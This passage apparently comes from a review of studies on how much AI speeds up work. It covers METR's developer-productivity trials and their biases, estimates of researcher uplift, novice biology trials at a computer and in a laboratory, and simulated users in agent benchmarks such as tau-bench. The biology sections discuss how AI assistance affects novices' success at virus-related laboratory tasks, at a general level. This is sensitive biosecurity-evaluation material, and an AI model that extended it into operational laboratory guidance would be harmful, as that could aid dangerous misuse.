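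Dropping tasks after they have been randomly assigned biases the comparison, just as uneven dropout does. Some developers in the follow-up were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If developers give up on the longest tasks they were assigned to do without AI, the average time without AI falls and AI looks less useful than it is. Adjusting for the developers' forecasts can correct some of this bias, but only if the forecasts are good.

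METR considers its estimates a likely lower bound on the true speedup for these developers. The main biases do lower the estimates, but it is much harder to judge by how much. TFD (2026) reanalysed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and found a 6% speedup overall. The speedup was 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The developer who seemed to benefit most had a speedup of 25%.

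TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and half of the developers were missing, and that the missing ones resembled those with the largest gains. Allowing for missing tasks raised the overall estimate from 6% to roughly 9%, and a similar calculation for missing developers gave about 28%, for an average of about 20%. TFD chose assumptions that favoured a large speedup and did not offer 20% as a best guess. The assumption about tasks may well be too strong, since 30% to 50% of developers withheld *some* tasks, which could be far fewer than half of all tasks. But the people who refused to take part may have gained much more than anyone who did, which would make even 20% too low.

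### Counting hours when agents do the work

Time was also hard to measure in the follow-up. An agent can run for an hour without attention, and some developers worked on something unrelated while they waited. They then found it hard to say how long either task had taken.

For example, a developer has two tasks, each of which needs an hour of their attention and an hour of work by an agent. They alternate between the two and finish both in two hours. Clock time counts those two hours once for each task, for a total of four. If each task would also have taken two hours by hand, a trial that recorded clock time would find no speedup, even though the developer finished both in half the time.

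Active human time avoids this double counting by including only the hours the person spends working on the task, here one hour each. It suits an employer whose main cost is staff time. It is less suitable when someone urgently needs the result, because an agent that takes ten minutes can score the same as one that takes all night. It also leaves out the cost of running the agent, so a study that uses it should report computing costs and clock time as well. People also have to decide whether glancing at an agent's progress every few minutes counts as work.

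### Randomising developers instead of tasks

METR has considered randomly assigning developers to use AI for all of their tasks or for none. This would reduce the incentive to withhold tasks. But someone who won't give up AI for half of their work is even less likely to risk giving it up for all of it, so more people would refuse to take part. The experiment would also need more participants, because it would no longer compare each developer with themselves.

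Randomising by person does have an advantage on long projects. Shen and Tamkin's results suggest that a developer who lets AI write part of a program may be slower to change it later. If a trial randomises by task instead, the same developer may also be slower on later tasks done without AI. Average performance would then fall both with and without AI, and comparing the two would not reveal the harm. Nor would it reveal a benefit that carried over, such as better documentation. A trial that kept each person in the same arm for months could detect both effects.

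Researchers could also run shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, in which more people might follow the rules. The pay would have to make up for what people lose by working without AI. If AI lets a developer do 20 hours' work in two, an ordinary hourly rate is unlikely to persuade them to work without it. Short experiments would be less useful for studying work that takes weeks.

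### Uplift on old tasks, on new tasks and in value

Even if every developer took part and submitted every task, a fair comparison of times could give the wrong idea of how much AI helps. People who have AI choose different work. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) separates three measures that this can pull apart:

- Uplift on old tasks is how much faster AI makes the work that people would do without it.
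- Uplift on new tasks is how much faster it makes the work that people choose once they have it.
- Uplift in value is how much more their work is worth in the same amount of time.

Suppose a researcher spends a 40-hour week on four data analyses, which take ten hours each. With AI, each analysis takes eight hours. The researcher could also make eight interactive charts for colleagues. A chart would take ten hours by hand, so it was never worth making, but with AI it takes one hour. Each analysis is worth ten points to the team, and each chart is worth two.

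With AI, the researcher does the same four analyses in 32 hours and uses the other eight to make the charts. Each measure then gives a different uplift:

| Measure | Calculation | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| On old tasks | 40 hours for the analyses by hand ÷ 32 with AI | 1.25 times |
| In value | 56 points with AI ÷ 40 without | 1.4 times |
| On new tasks | 120 hours for the analyses and charts by hand ÷ 40 with AI | 3 times |

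The researcher can accurately say they did three weeks' work in one, but the team got only 40% more value, because most of those three weeks would have been spent on charts that nobody thought were worth making by hand.

METR argues that uplift in value should generally lie between uplift on old tasks and uplift on new tasks. It should be at least as large as uplift on old tasks, because people can always spend the time they save on more of the same work. In the example, a fifth analysis in the spare eight hours would have given 50 points, or exactly 1.25 times as many. It should be no larger than uplift on new tasks, because that measure counts the full time each new job would have taken by hand, and people had already judged many of those jobs not worth that time. Economists have a similar problem when they measure the cost of living. When one product becomes much cheaper, people buy more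 of it, so the gain looks smaller if economists price last year's shopping and larger if they price this year's.

The ordering assumes that people spend their time sensibly. If the researcher enjoyed making the charts but they were worth nothing, value would not rise, even though AI sped up the old tasks.

The early-2025 trial probably came closest to measuring uplift on old tasks, since the developers mostly chose work that their projects needed anyway. In the follow-up, some developers said that agents had changed the kinds of work they took on. Withholding the tasks best suited to AI would have moved the estimate back towards uplift on old tasks, so the result could understate AI's value even if it were exactly right for the tasks studied.

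Records of AI use can have the opposite problem, because they show what people asked an agent to do, including work they would never have done by hand. A study in METR's *Notes* used 5,305 transcripts of METR's technical staff working with the coding agent Claude Code, and aimed only to put an upper limit on productivity gains.

### What people say they gained

Surveys can reach the people who refuse to join trials. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers separately about changes in speed, meaning how long tasks took, and in value, meaning what "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable". The median worker reported a 1.4- to 2-fold change in the value of their work. *METR's latest AI survey says developers feel faster, but value is murkier* (2026) gives the median change in speed as threefold. Task substitution would produce this gap, although people may also have overestimated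 both changes.

In the early-2025 trial, developers believed that tasks took 0.80 times as long with AI when they took 1.19 times as long, so they overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5. If the survey's respondents made the same mistake, their threefold gain in speed would really be twofold, and a small reported gain would really be a loss. There is no good reason to expect exactly the same mistake, because some of the trial's developers were new to Cursor and people may judge better with practice.

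Anthropic relied partly on a survey of its staff to argue that AI was not dangerously accelerating its research. METR (2026) replied that the answers were little evidence either way. Its reasons included the small sample, the wording of the questions and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions.

### Estimating researcher uplift from code

Another approach starts from what researchers produce. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to work out what this meant for researchers' total useful output, and presents the result as a personal view that others at METR dispute.

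The simplest version uses a standard economic formula in which output depends on two kinds of work, coding and everything else:

Y = C^β × R^(1 − β)

If the amount of code a researcher produces increases by a factor of M and the amount of other work stays the same, the value of the researcher's output increases by a factor of M^β, where β is the share of time spent on coding before AI. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, this researcher uplift is √8, or about 2.8.

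Kwa also varied how easily coding could replace other research work, and the estimate barely changed. It is much more sensitive to β, which Kwa set at 0.5 after asking people what seemed reasonable. Uplift would be about 1.9 if researchers had spent 30% of their time coding, and about 4.3 if they had spent 70%.

Eight times as much code may also not be eight times as valuable. Among the ten developers in the early-2025 trial who completed tasks both with and without AI, tasks that allowed AI involved 1.22 to 2.57 times as many added lines of code (95% confidence interval). Dividing Anthropic's eightfold increase by those figures and applying the same formula gives a researcher uplift between about 1.8 and 2.6. Task substitution is another concern. Kwa reports that people at METR now generate a lot of code they would never have written by hand, such as a tool for drawing the dependencies between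 a project's tasks. After considering these problems, Kwa gave a central estimate for Anthropic of about 2.5 times.

This is a useful check on surveys, but it still relies on a series of assumptions about how code turns into research. It also describes people's output rather than the pace of AI progress, which depends on computing power too. Under one estimate Kwa uses of how the two combine, making researchers 2.8 times as productive would speed up progress only 1.8 times if computing power stayed the same. Company data could improve the estimate, but outsiders may not be able to examine it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

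### The same task with two models

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids several of these problems. All participants had the same task, which was to speed up a script for fine-tuning (training an existing model further on new data). The pilot randomly assigned each participant to work with either Claude Fable 5 or Opus 4.6, an older model from the same company, and gave everyone eight hours of active human time.

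The researchers compared how long people with each model needed to reach the same result. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight:

speedup = 8 ÷ 4.4 ≈ 1.8

That is a 45% reduction in time, the measure the earlier trials used. But those trials compared working with AI to working without it, so the figures don't show that AI's benefit rose from 18% to 45%.

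Comparing two models removes the main reason for refusing, because nobody has to work without AI. The researchers also chose the task, so participants couldn't hold back the tasks best suited to AI or switch to different ones. They measured active human time, so people could leave an agent running without the wait counting against them.

The design also has limitations. A person can't do the same task twice without remembering what worked, so the comparison is again between different people, and a few strong engineers could influence the result. Participants also didn't choose what to work on, which is a large part of research. A script's running time is easy to measure, so people and agents can test one idea after another. A better model might help much less with research that takes months to show whether an idea was good. The pilot, which METR published as an unpolished note, used a single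 optimisation task, so it is better evidence that the method is workable than that Fable 5 makes researchers in general 1.8 times as productive.

A time ratio can also make a small difference in results look large. Suppose the script originally takes 60 minutes to run, and people with the older model get it down to 30 minutes after eight hours of work. People with the newer model reach 30 minutes after 4.4 hours, but then run out of good ideas and finish at 27. They reached the same point 1.8 times as fast, but their final script takes only 10% less time to run than the other group's. If they had found a new approach in the last hour and finished at 10 minutes, the speedup would still be 1.8. Reporting the results at every hour would show which of these had happened.

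Like any comparison with an older model, the pilot can't show how much AI helps in total. If Opus 4.6 made people 1.5 times as fast at this task as they would be alone, Fable 5 would make them about 2.7 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 made no difference, Fable 5 would make them 1.8 times as fast. A few participants willing to work without AI could help tell these cases apart, but they would probably be the people who valued AI least.

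It would be easier to add runs in which each model works on the script alone. Making a script faster is a well-defined job, so an agent might do most of it without help. Comparing these runs with the pilot would show whether people's eight hours of work with Fable 5 made the results much better. If the model did as well alone, its advantage in the pilot would come from needing less human help.

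## Studies of novices doing biology tasks for hours and weeks

In early 2025, AI models began to outscore specialists on written questions about laboratory virology. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR. Until then, a developer could cite below-expert scores as evidence that its model added little biological risk. Developers could no longer make that argument about models with such high scores, but the scores did not prove that the models added substantial risk, because nobody knew whether they would enable an untrained person to do laboratory work that was otherwise beyond them.

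There were reasons to doubt that AI could help novices with biology tasks. A beginner may not know what to ask, or may not notice when an answer is wrong. Much laboratory skill is also tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice and find hard to put into words. Two studies using models from mid-2025 tested novices, one at a computer and the other in a laboratory, and their main results seem to disagree.

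### Hours at a computer

Zhang and colleagues, mostly from the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks. Some were multiple-choice questions, while others required programming or long-form design. The novices had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks. The AI group could use several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and compare their answers, while the control group had ordinary web search.

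The headline finding is that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). This number is an odds ratio, which is easy to misread. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and an odds ratio divides one group's odds by the other's:

odds ratio = [p₂ ÷ (1 − p₂)] ÷ [p₁ ÷ (1 − p₁)]

Here p₁ is the success rate without AI and p₂ is the rate with it. After statistical adjustment, accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, so novices with models gave about 3.4 times as many correct answers. The odds ratio and the ratio of success rates are fairly close when success is rare, but they diverge quickly as it becomes more common. If novices had started at 50%, the same odds ratio would have raised their accuracy to 81%, only 1.6 times as high.

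By either measure this is a large uplift, and it appeared on seven of the eight task sets. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices averaged 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them. Experts using the internet but no AI scored 22.2%. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four sets for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the researchers say the novices had ample time.

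Models alone often did even better than the novices using them. On a molecular biology test, models alone scored 49.2%, experts 32.5%, and novices using models 25.3%. Like the patients in the Oxford-led medical trial, the novices did not get everything they could from the models. Some may also have abandoned correct answers. Most tried to verify the models' answers, which is usually a good habit but helps less when the checker has much less expertise than the source. Those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

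On one question set, Humanity's Last Exam, novices with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that working back and forth with a model is especially valuable on open-ended questions. This is the study's clearest case of synergy, but it is also one of its least reliable results, because other advantages could explain the novices' higher score. A few participants found questions from this set posted in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on it early. Participants could also search the web and consult a tool that wrote research reports, while the models working alone answered from a single prompt.

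Only one task set showed no uplift, a long virology design problem on which novices scored 58.2% with the internet alone and 53.4% with models. All participants had received a key research paper, so they mostly had to interpret a source instead of finding one. That may explain why the models didn't help, and it suggests that on other tasks they helped partly by finding the right information. But the researchers also accidentally left out a required part of the instructions, so this result is weak evidence either way.

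The main result has other weaknesses. Ten people without a science or engineering background did six of the eight task sets, the multiple-choice and written ones, over two months. They alternated between working with and without AI in a fixed pattern. Alternation spreads the effects of practice fairly evenly, but it is weaker than random assignment because anyone who knows which condition comes next can influence, even unintentionally, which question goes with it. The larger problem is that only ten people did these tasks. The other 47 participants had technical backgrounds and did the programming and design tasks, usually one each, after random assignment.

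Some participants had also evaluated or prompted language models before, so they may have been novices at biology but not at AI. Most of those who did the written tasks were staff paid by the hour, with no bonus for correct answers. Zhang and colleagues point out that this gave participants little reason to cheat. It also gave them little reason to keep searching when they got stuck on a hard question, which could have lowered the control scores in particular.

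In the study, 89.6% of participants gave no indication in their written responses that they had difficulty getting sensitive information. The abstract says they reported little difficulty, but some may have had difficulty and not mentioned it, so the finding on safeguards is weaker than the abstract suggests. Still, participants would probably have complained more if refusals had been frequent.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

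In the laboratory trial, which ran from June to August 2025, Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 of the 153 participants to have access to the internet and leading AI models, and the other 76 to have access to the internet only. Most participants were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject, so they knew some science but were novices at laboratory work. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests.

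The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus that is harmless to people, and measuring RNA. The middle three formed the core sequence, which stood in for the essential steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received a goal for each task and access to an equipped laboratory, but no instructions. They had to work out which methods and supplies to use, and could attempt each task as often as they liked.

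Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with the internet only (6.6%). The researchers compared the arms with a risk ratio, which is the success rate in one arm divided by the success rate in the other. The name comes from medicine, where the outcome is more often an illness than a success:

risk ratio = 5.2% ÷ 6.6% ≈ 0.79

A risk ratio of 1 means no difference. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with the model cutting novices' chances to about a quarter or more than doubling them.

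The trial had only nine completions in total, so one more success with models and one fewer without would have reversed the result, giving a risk ratio of 1.23. Hong and colleagues calculate that, given the control arm's 6.6% success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (to a rate of about 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling (to about 17%). The trial is therefore decent evidence against a very large effect but poor evidence about a moderate one. It also used a one-sided test for benefit, so it could not have found a statistically significant harm.

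Results for the separate tasks, from Active Site, the nonprofit that led the trial, show where participants got stuck:

| Task | Succeeded with models | Succeeded with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

If success on each of the three core tasks were independent, multiplying their success rates would give the share of participants who completed all three, about 2% with models and 1% without. The real figures are higher, partly because participants had to succeed with the cells before they could attempt virus production, and probably also because some people were good at all the tasks. A few unusually able participants in either arm can decide the main result of a trial like this.

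### Scoring partial progress

The main result counts a person who gets nine-tenths of the way through a procedure as a failure, just like a person who never starts it. Hong and colleagues therefore also measured partial progress in several ways, some of which they had planned in advance.

The cell culture task provides the best evidence that AI helped. The rates were 69% in the AI arm and 55% in the other arm, a difference that just missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the rates were 80% and 63%, and the difference was significant (P = 0.025). The two arms lost almost the same number of people to this attendance cutoff (13 and 12), which eases the concern that excluding people biased the randomised comparison. A stronger reason for caution is that the researchers tested four tasks without adjusting for the higher chance of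 a false positive. They argue that each task measures a distinct skill, which is a fair defence for readers interested in cell culture in particular, but less so for those looking for any sign that AI helped.

People with models also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average, and needed fewer attempts. The average counts people who never succeeded as taking until the end of the observation period, so the six-day difference partly reflects the higher success rate. There was no clear difference in speed on the other tasks or on the core sequence. Participants worked on several tasks in parallel, so the time to finish any one task is a rough measure.

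For the finest measure, the researchers divided the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 smaller steps and recorded how many people got past each one. The arm with models was ahead at 21 of them. The exception was the last step of DNA assembly. (Active Site gives the count as 16 of 17 in its own summary, with the same single exception.)

A lead at 21 of 22 steps is much weaker evidence than it would be if the steps were independent, because nobody reaches the fifth step of a procedure without passing the first four. If ten more people in one arm begin a task, and everyone then advances at the same rate, that arm will probably lead at every later step, even if AI affected only the decision to begin. The researchers therefore modelled how far each person got on each task. They estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that models helped people get further. This is encouraging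 but not overwhelming evidence of a benefit.

Getting more people started could still matter. Eight weeks is a short time for a beginner, and someone who has reached a late step might finish with another month or might stay stuck. A trial that stops after eight weeks can't show which. A lead in the earlier steps may not mean that more people finish, since in the DNA task people with models were ahead until the end and then slightly behind.

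Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. The model treats the effects of AI on different tasks as related, so data from the other tasks inform the estimate for a task with few successes. It also allows for some participants being more skilled overall. For a typical new task of the same kind, the estimated risk ratio is 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), and the probability that AI helps at all is about 86%.

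For the core sequence, the same model gives a risk ratio of 1.32, although the observed ratio was 0.79, because better results on other tasks pulled the estimate up. This is reasonable if AI helps with laboratory tasks in broadly similar ways, but misleading if it helps with only some of them. The researchers also turned to this analysis because completions were so rare, so it can't settle the question that the main comparison left open. Even a ratio of 1.32 would raise the control arm's completion rate only from 6.6% to about 8.7%, or fewer than two extra completions in an arm of 77.

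### How participants used the models

Participants in the AI arm sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but both arms named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Watching someone handle cells probably teaches things that a written answer leaves out. In the AI arm, 40% of participants never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a failed experiment.

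Between the second week and the eighth, participants with models came to think the models had helped them less, while participants without them grew more convinced that a model would have helped. Both groups reported similar frustration and effort throughout, so the work alone doesn't explain why the first group's opinion of the models fell.

Heavier AI use was not correlated with better results on the cell task, and neither was uploading more images. But these correlations could hide a real benefit, because people who were struggling may have asked for more help. The researchers also looked for groups that gained more from AI, such as people with more biology or AI experience, and found none. They could test this only on the cell task, because too few people succeeded at the later tasks. Even there, a trial of this size could easily miss such differences.

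### Unskilled hands or wrong plans

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, compares the two studies and suggests that uplift from AI may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. The difference is smaller than the published figures suggest, because 4.16 is an odds ratio and 1.42 is a risk ratio. As ratios of success rates, they are about 3.4 and 1.4. The studies also used different participants, tasks and scoring.

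The laboratory results fit this explanation badly in one respect. The models seemed to help most with growing cells, a manual skill that people traditionally learn from a mentor. By the end, they seemed to give no help with assembling DNA, which begins with planning that anyone can do at a computer. Hong and colleagues noticed that the models often gave wrong answers on the DNA task, and that people with models first requested supplies sooner but were no more likely to request the right ones.

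In November 2026, researchers at SecureBio and the think tank RAND followed this up using the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) concentrated on one planning step in the DNA task. Before doing anything by hand, participants had to choose which of the supplied pieces of DNA to join and how. The choice needed no manual skill, and the researchers expected models to get it right given enough context.

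The trial's original records overstated how many people got this step right. Of the 60 people in the AI arm who requested materials, 56 were recorded as requesting the correct ones, but many of the 56 had asked for several pieces that included the correct ones. Because only 12 went on to succeed, most of the failures had seemed to come from work at the bench. According to the notebooks, however, 27 people combined the wrong pieces in their last attempt, and another four used the right pieces but the wrong method.

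| Outcome for the 77 people with models | By the original records | By the notebooks |
|---|---|---|
| Requested no materials | 17 | 17 |
| Made an unworkable choice | 4 | 31 |
| Made a workable choice but did not succeed | 44 | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |

In the original count, 56 people reached the hands-on stage with a sound plan, and 12 of them (21%) succeeded. Only 29 people are in that group under the new count, still with 12 successes, so the success rate rises to 41%. Bad plans then account for nearly twice as many failures as the hands-on stage.

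Rodriguez and colleagues rightly describe 41% as an upper bound on the hands-on success rate, because the people who planned well may also have been better at the hands-on work. If the 31 people with unworkable plans had received good ones and succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 13 more would have finished, raising the arm's success rate from 16% to about 32%. If those 31 people were less skilled, the gain would have been smaller, possibly zero.

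A wrong choice also doesn't prove that the model gave wrong advice. A participant may have left out information the model needed, or ignored a good suggestion. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models made consequential mistakes and were particularly weak when prompts were poor, so some of the failures probably came from the exchange between person and model. Novices write more poor prompts than experts do, so benchmark questions written by experts would not expose that weakness.

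These counts also cover only people with models, so they are limited evidence about uplift. The control arm did about as well on the DNA task, with 18% succeeding. If the control arm made just as many bad plans, the models merely failed to help, but if it made fewer, the models may have led some people to get a choice wrong that they would have got right by searching the web. Finding out would require reading the control arm's notebooks in the same way.

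The researchers did all of this analysis after the fact. They chose a step where they expected models to be useful and could check the answer, so it is probably not typical of the other steps. They also judged each person by their last attempt, so someone who had a good plan in week four, failed at the bench, and switched to a bad plan in week seven would count as a planning failure.

Even so, the reanalysis changes what the trial implies about the future. A new model release can correct wrong advice, whereas better models might make little difference for years if the main obstacle were novices' lack of manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes and handle poor prompts much better. They conclude that a new trial could find greater uplift.

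Other evidence makes this plausible. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. The effects had largely disappeared for 44% and weakened considerably for another 34%. Most of those that disappeared were failures of capability, such as inventing references. The DNA task was also held back by a failure of capability.

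How people use models may change more slowly than the models do. A newer model can give the right answer to a question that a participant typed in 2025, but that doesn't show whether the participant would have believed it, asked a sensible follow-up or carried out the plan. In the computer-based study, participants often did worse than models that could already answer correctly, so much of a model's ability can be lost when a person uses it. Only another trial with people can measure how much they benefit from better models.

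### Forecasts against results

The trial's result surprised most of the specialists who had tried to predict it. Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) how many novices would complete the core sequence in each arm.

| Median forecast | Internet only | With models | Second divided by first |
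|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The superforecasters' predictions of the success rates were clearly the closest, followed by the biosecurity experts' and then the virologists'. People who have done a procedure for years may forget how hard it was to learn.

The virologists were closer, however, on how much AI would help. They expected the models to raise success by about a third, almost exactly matching the pooled estimate of a 1.32-fold increase for the core sequence, while the superforecasters expected a doubling. These expected increases come from dividing one median by another, which is crude, and the institute warns that differences between such small groups are noisy. Still, the virologists seem to have misjudged the novices' abilities more than the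 effect of AI.

Written forecasts like these are useful because almost any result looks obvious afterwards. Without them, critics could have dismissed the trial as confirming that laboratory work is hard, but the forecasts show that most experts had expected something else. The institute also checked whether the evidence changed anyone's mind by asking for the probability that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. After learning the results, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered again lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

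That change is modest, which is appropriate after a trial with nine completions. The forecasters were responding to the headline result and had not seen the later evidence that a planning step in the DNA task, with models that are now out of date, accounted for many of the failures.

They also predicted the results of repeat trials. Their median forecast was that 7% of novices using 2026 models would complete the core sequence, rising to 11% by 2030. The 2026 forecast is barely above the 6.6% of the control arm who completed it without AI in 2025. It could be too low if newer models really have stopped recommending unworkable plans and novices follow their advice. But a repeat trial of the same size could easily miss a rise of a few percentage points, so it would test the forecast properly only if the improvement were large.

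### Preparing for the next trial

A researcher who helped run the trial drew five lessons from it in a personal account for METR. The first is that a company may have only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, which is too short for a trial lasting months. This is the reason for running regular trials alongside quick benchmark tests.

The second lesson is that money is not the main obstacle to running such trials. The trial cost $1.9 million, more than the estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test but less than the $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions. Developers can reuse a benchmark on every new model, but within months models surpass the experts on most biology benchmarks, which are then no longer useful for ruling out danger.

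The account also raises the problem of finding a model's wrong advice in hundreds of pages of conversations. The DNA task shows why studies should budget for this work from the start. The trial ended in August 2025, and the recount from the notebooks appeared in November 2026. For most of the time between, people argued over whether the result reflected tacit knowledge or weak models, but they lacked evidence that could have helped them decide. A team that had planned to compare requests, advice and actions at each step could have included part of the answer in its first report.

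The trial covered only one route to harm, in which a novice uses AI to do basic laboratory work. It supplied the equipment and materials, which a real novice would have to obtain, and kept the tasks separate, so no participant had to complete a whole project. METR calls for pilot studies of harder cases, such as whether AI helps a team of experts design something new. Experts are scarce, and success is harder to define when there is no established procedure for comparison. Those trials would also need stricter oversight, since a successful result could be dangerous.

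A trial like this is one piece of evidence among several, and nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate the danger outside them. They could understate it because participants are inexperienced with AI, or overstate it because participants have a fully equipped laboratory and unlimited attempts, which few people working in secret would have.

Finally, developers should build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed. Filters that block dangerous biology requests take months to develop, and early versions also refuse legitimate questions from scientists. A company that starts after a worrying result would have to delay its next model or release it without properly testing the filters. If it decides in advance which result would trigger stronger protection, it has time to prepare.

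## Simulated users in place of participants

Studies with human participants can be slow and expensive, as the laboratory trial with novices was. A simulated user, a language model that plays the part of the human, can hold thousands of conversations overnight for the price of the computing. It also keeps no memory of earlier runs, so a developer can repeat the same test on successive versions of an agent. The test is repeatable only while the model behind the simulated user remains available. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) considered using Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the comparison in *Lost in Simulation*, but it had already been retired.

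### How a simulated user works

The best-studied example is tau-bench, a test of customer service agents with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. For each task, the designer writes instructions for the customer, with a goal, some facts and perhaps a personality. For instance, a customer might want to return an air purifier and know their name and postcode but not the order number. Only the simulated user sees these instructions. The agent has the company's rules and tools for looking up and changing its records. The two exchange messages until the customer ends the conversation. A program then checks whether the records match the one correct final state and whether the agent gave the customer all the information the task required.

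Some tests use a language model instead of a program as the judge. On longer work, such as building an app, the simulated user may also have to review the files and either accept them or ask for changes.

An evaluation with a simulated user estimates the assisted score, using a model in place of the person. The estimate depends on the simulated user and the scoring as well as the agent, so a change in the simulated user or the scoring can look like a change in the agent.

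### The same test with 451 people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, ran tau-bench with 451 people in place of the simulated customer. Three people attempted each of the 165 tasks, playing the customer and talking to an agent based on GPT-5.2. The researchers then had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent, and scored how closely each model resembled the people:

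Index = [D₁ + D₂ + D₃ + D₄ + 100 × (1 − ECE) + E] / 6

The four D scores compare simulated users with people on communication style, how much information they give and when, how they handle uncertainty and questions, and how they react when something goes wrong. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the agent's success rates with simulated users and with people, calculated within groups of similarly difficult tasks. E measures how closely the model's ratings of the agent match people's ratings.

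Each D score averages several comparisons of this form:

match = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

Here M is the simulator's figure and H is the people's, so equal figures score 100. The formula gives these results for four of the behaviours when GPT-4o plays the customer:

| Share of the user's messages that | GPT-4o | People | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have three words or fewer | 1.0% | 29.0% | 7 |
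| Contain a polite phrase | 49.0% | 15.3% | 48 |
| Express uncertainty | 14.6% | 7.3% | 67 |
| Suggest a different approach | 19.1% | 8.4% | 61 |

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, had an index of 76.0. The three groups of human participants scored 92.7 when compared with one another, which makes 92.7 a fairer target than 100. The largest gap was in communication style, where DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 45 and people scored 87. More capable models were not reliably better at imitating people, except within the GPT family.

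Simulated customers tended to give all the relevant details early, stay polite and help the agent recover from its mistakes. In the air purifier task, one participant typed little more than a name and postcode, then said they weren't sure which order it was. That conversation took eight turns, while GPT-4o finished the same task in three.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. Most of the general-purpose simulators produced higher success rates, up to 77.8%. Zhou, Sun and colleagues conclude that simulators put the agent in an "easy mode". This is plausible, but they did not change the simulators' behaviours one at a time to find out which ones raised the score.

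With four models trained elsewhere to imitate users or sound human, the success rate was instead lower than with people. The researchers attributed this to the models' trouble following complicated role-play instructions rather than to greater realism. A simulator that was too helpful on some tasks and too confused on others could therefore happen to match the success rate seen with people.

Asking a model to act more like a person didn't fix the problem either. On 50 tasks, the researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on those tasks. But the share of messages showing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29.

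The comparison with people also has weaknesses. Participants were playing a role, so the agent's mistakes, such as booking the wrong flight, had no real consequences for them. The researchers used a language model to screen out conversations with poor role-playing. In a check against one researcher's judgements, it rejected six of the 40 conversations that the researcher would have kept. If it tended to reject confused or careless people, the remaining participants were easier to imitate than real customers would be.

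The scoring program's results often differed from the participants' judgments too. Participants considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the program marked as failed, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it marked as passed. Some of this difference comes from the program's design, since it accepts only one final state and gives the same mark for completing a request as for correctly refusing one. But a customer can also leave happy without realising that the agent changed the wrong order. Replacing the simulator with people makes the conversation more realistic, but evaluators still have to decide what should count as success.

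### Errors that cancel out in the average

Changing only the simulator can change the agent's score. Seshadri and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the agent on all the retail tasks and used four models to simulate the customer. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. A developer who upgraded the simulator between two tests could mistake the nine-point difference for an improvement in the agent.

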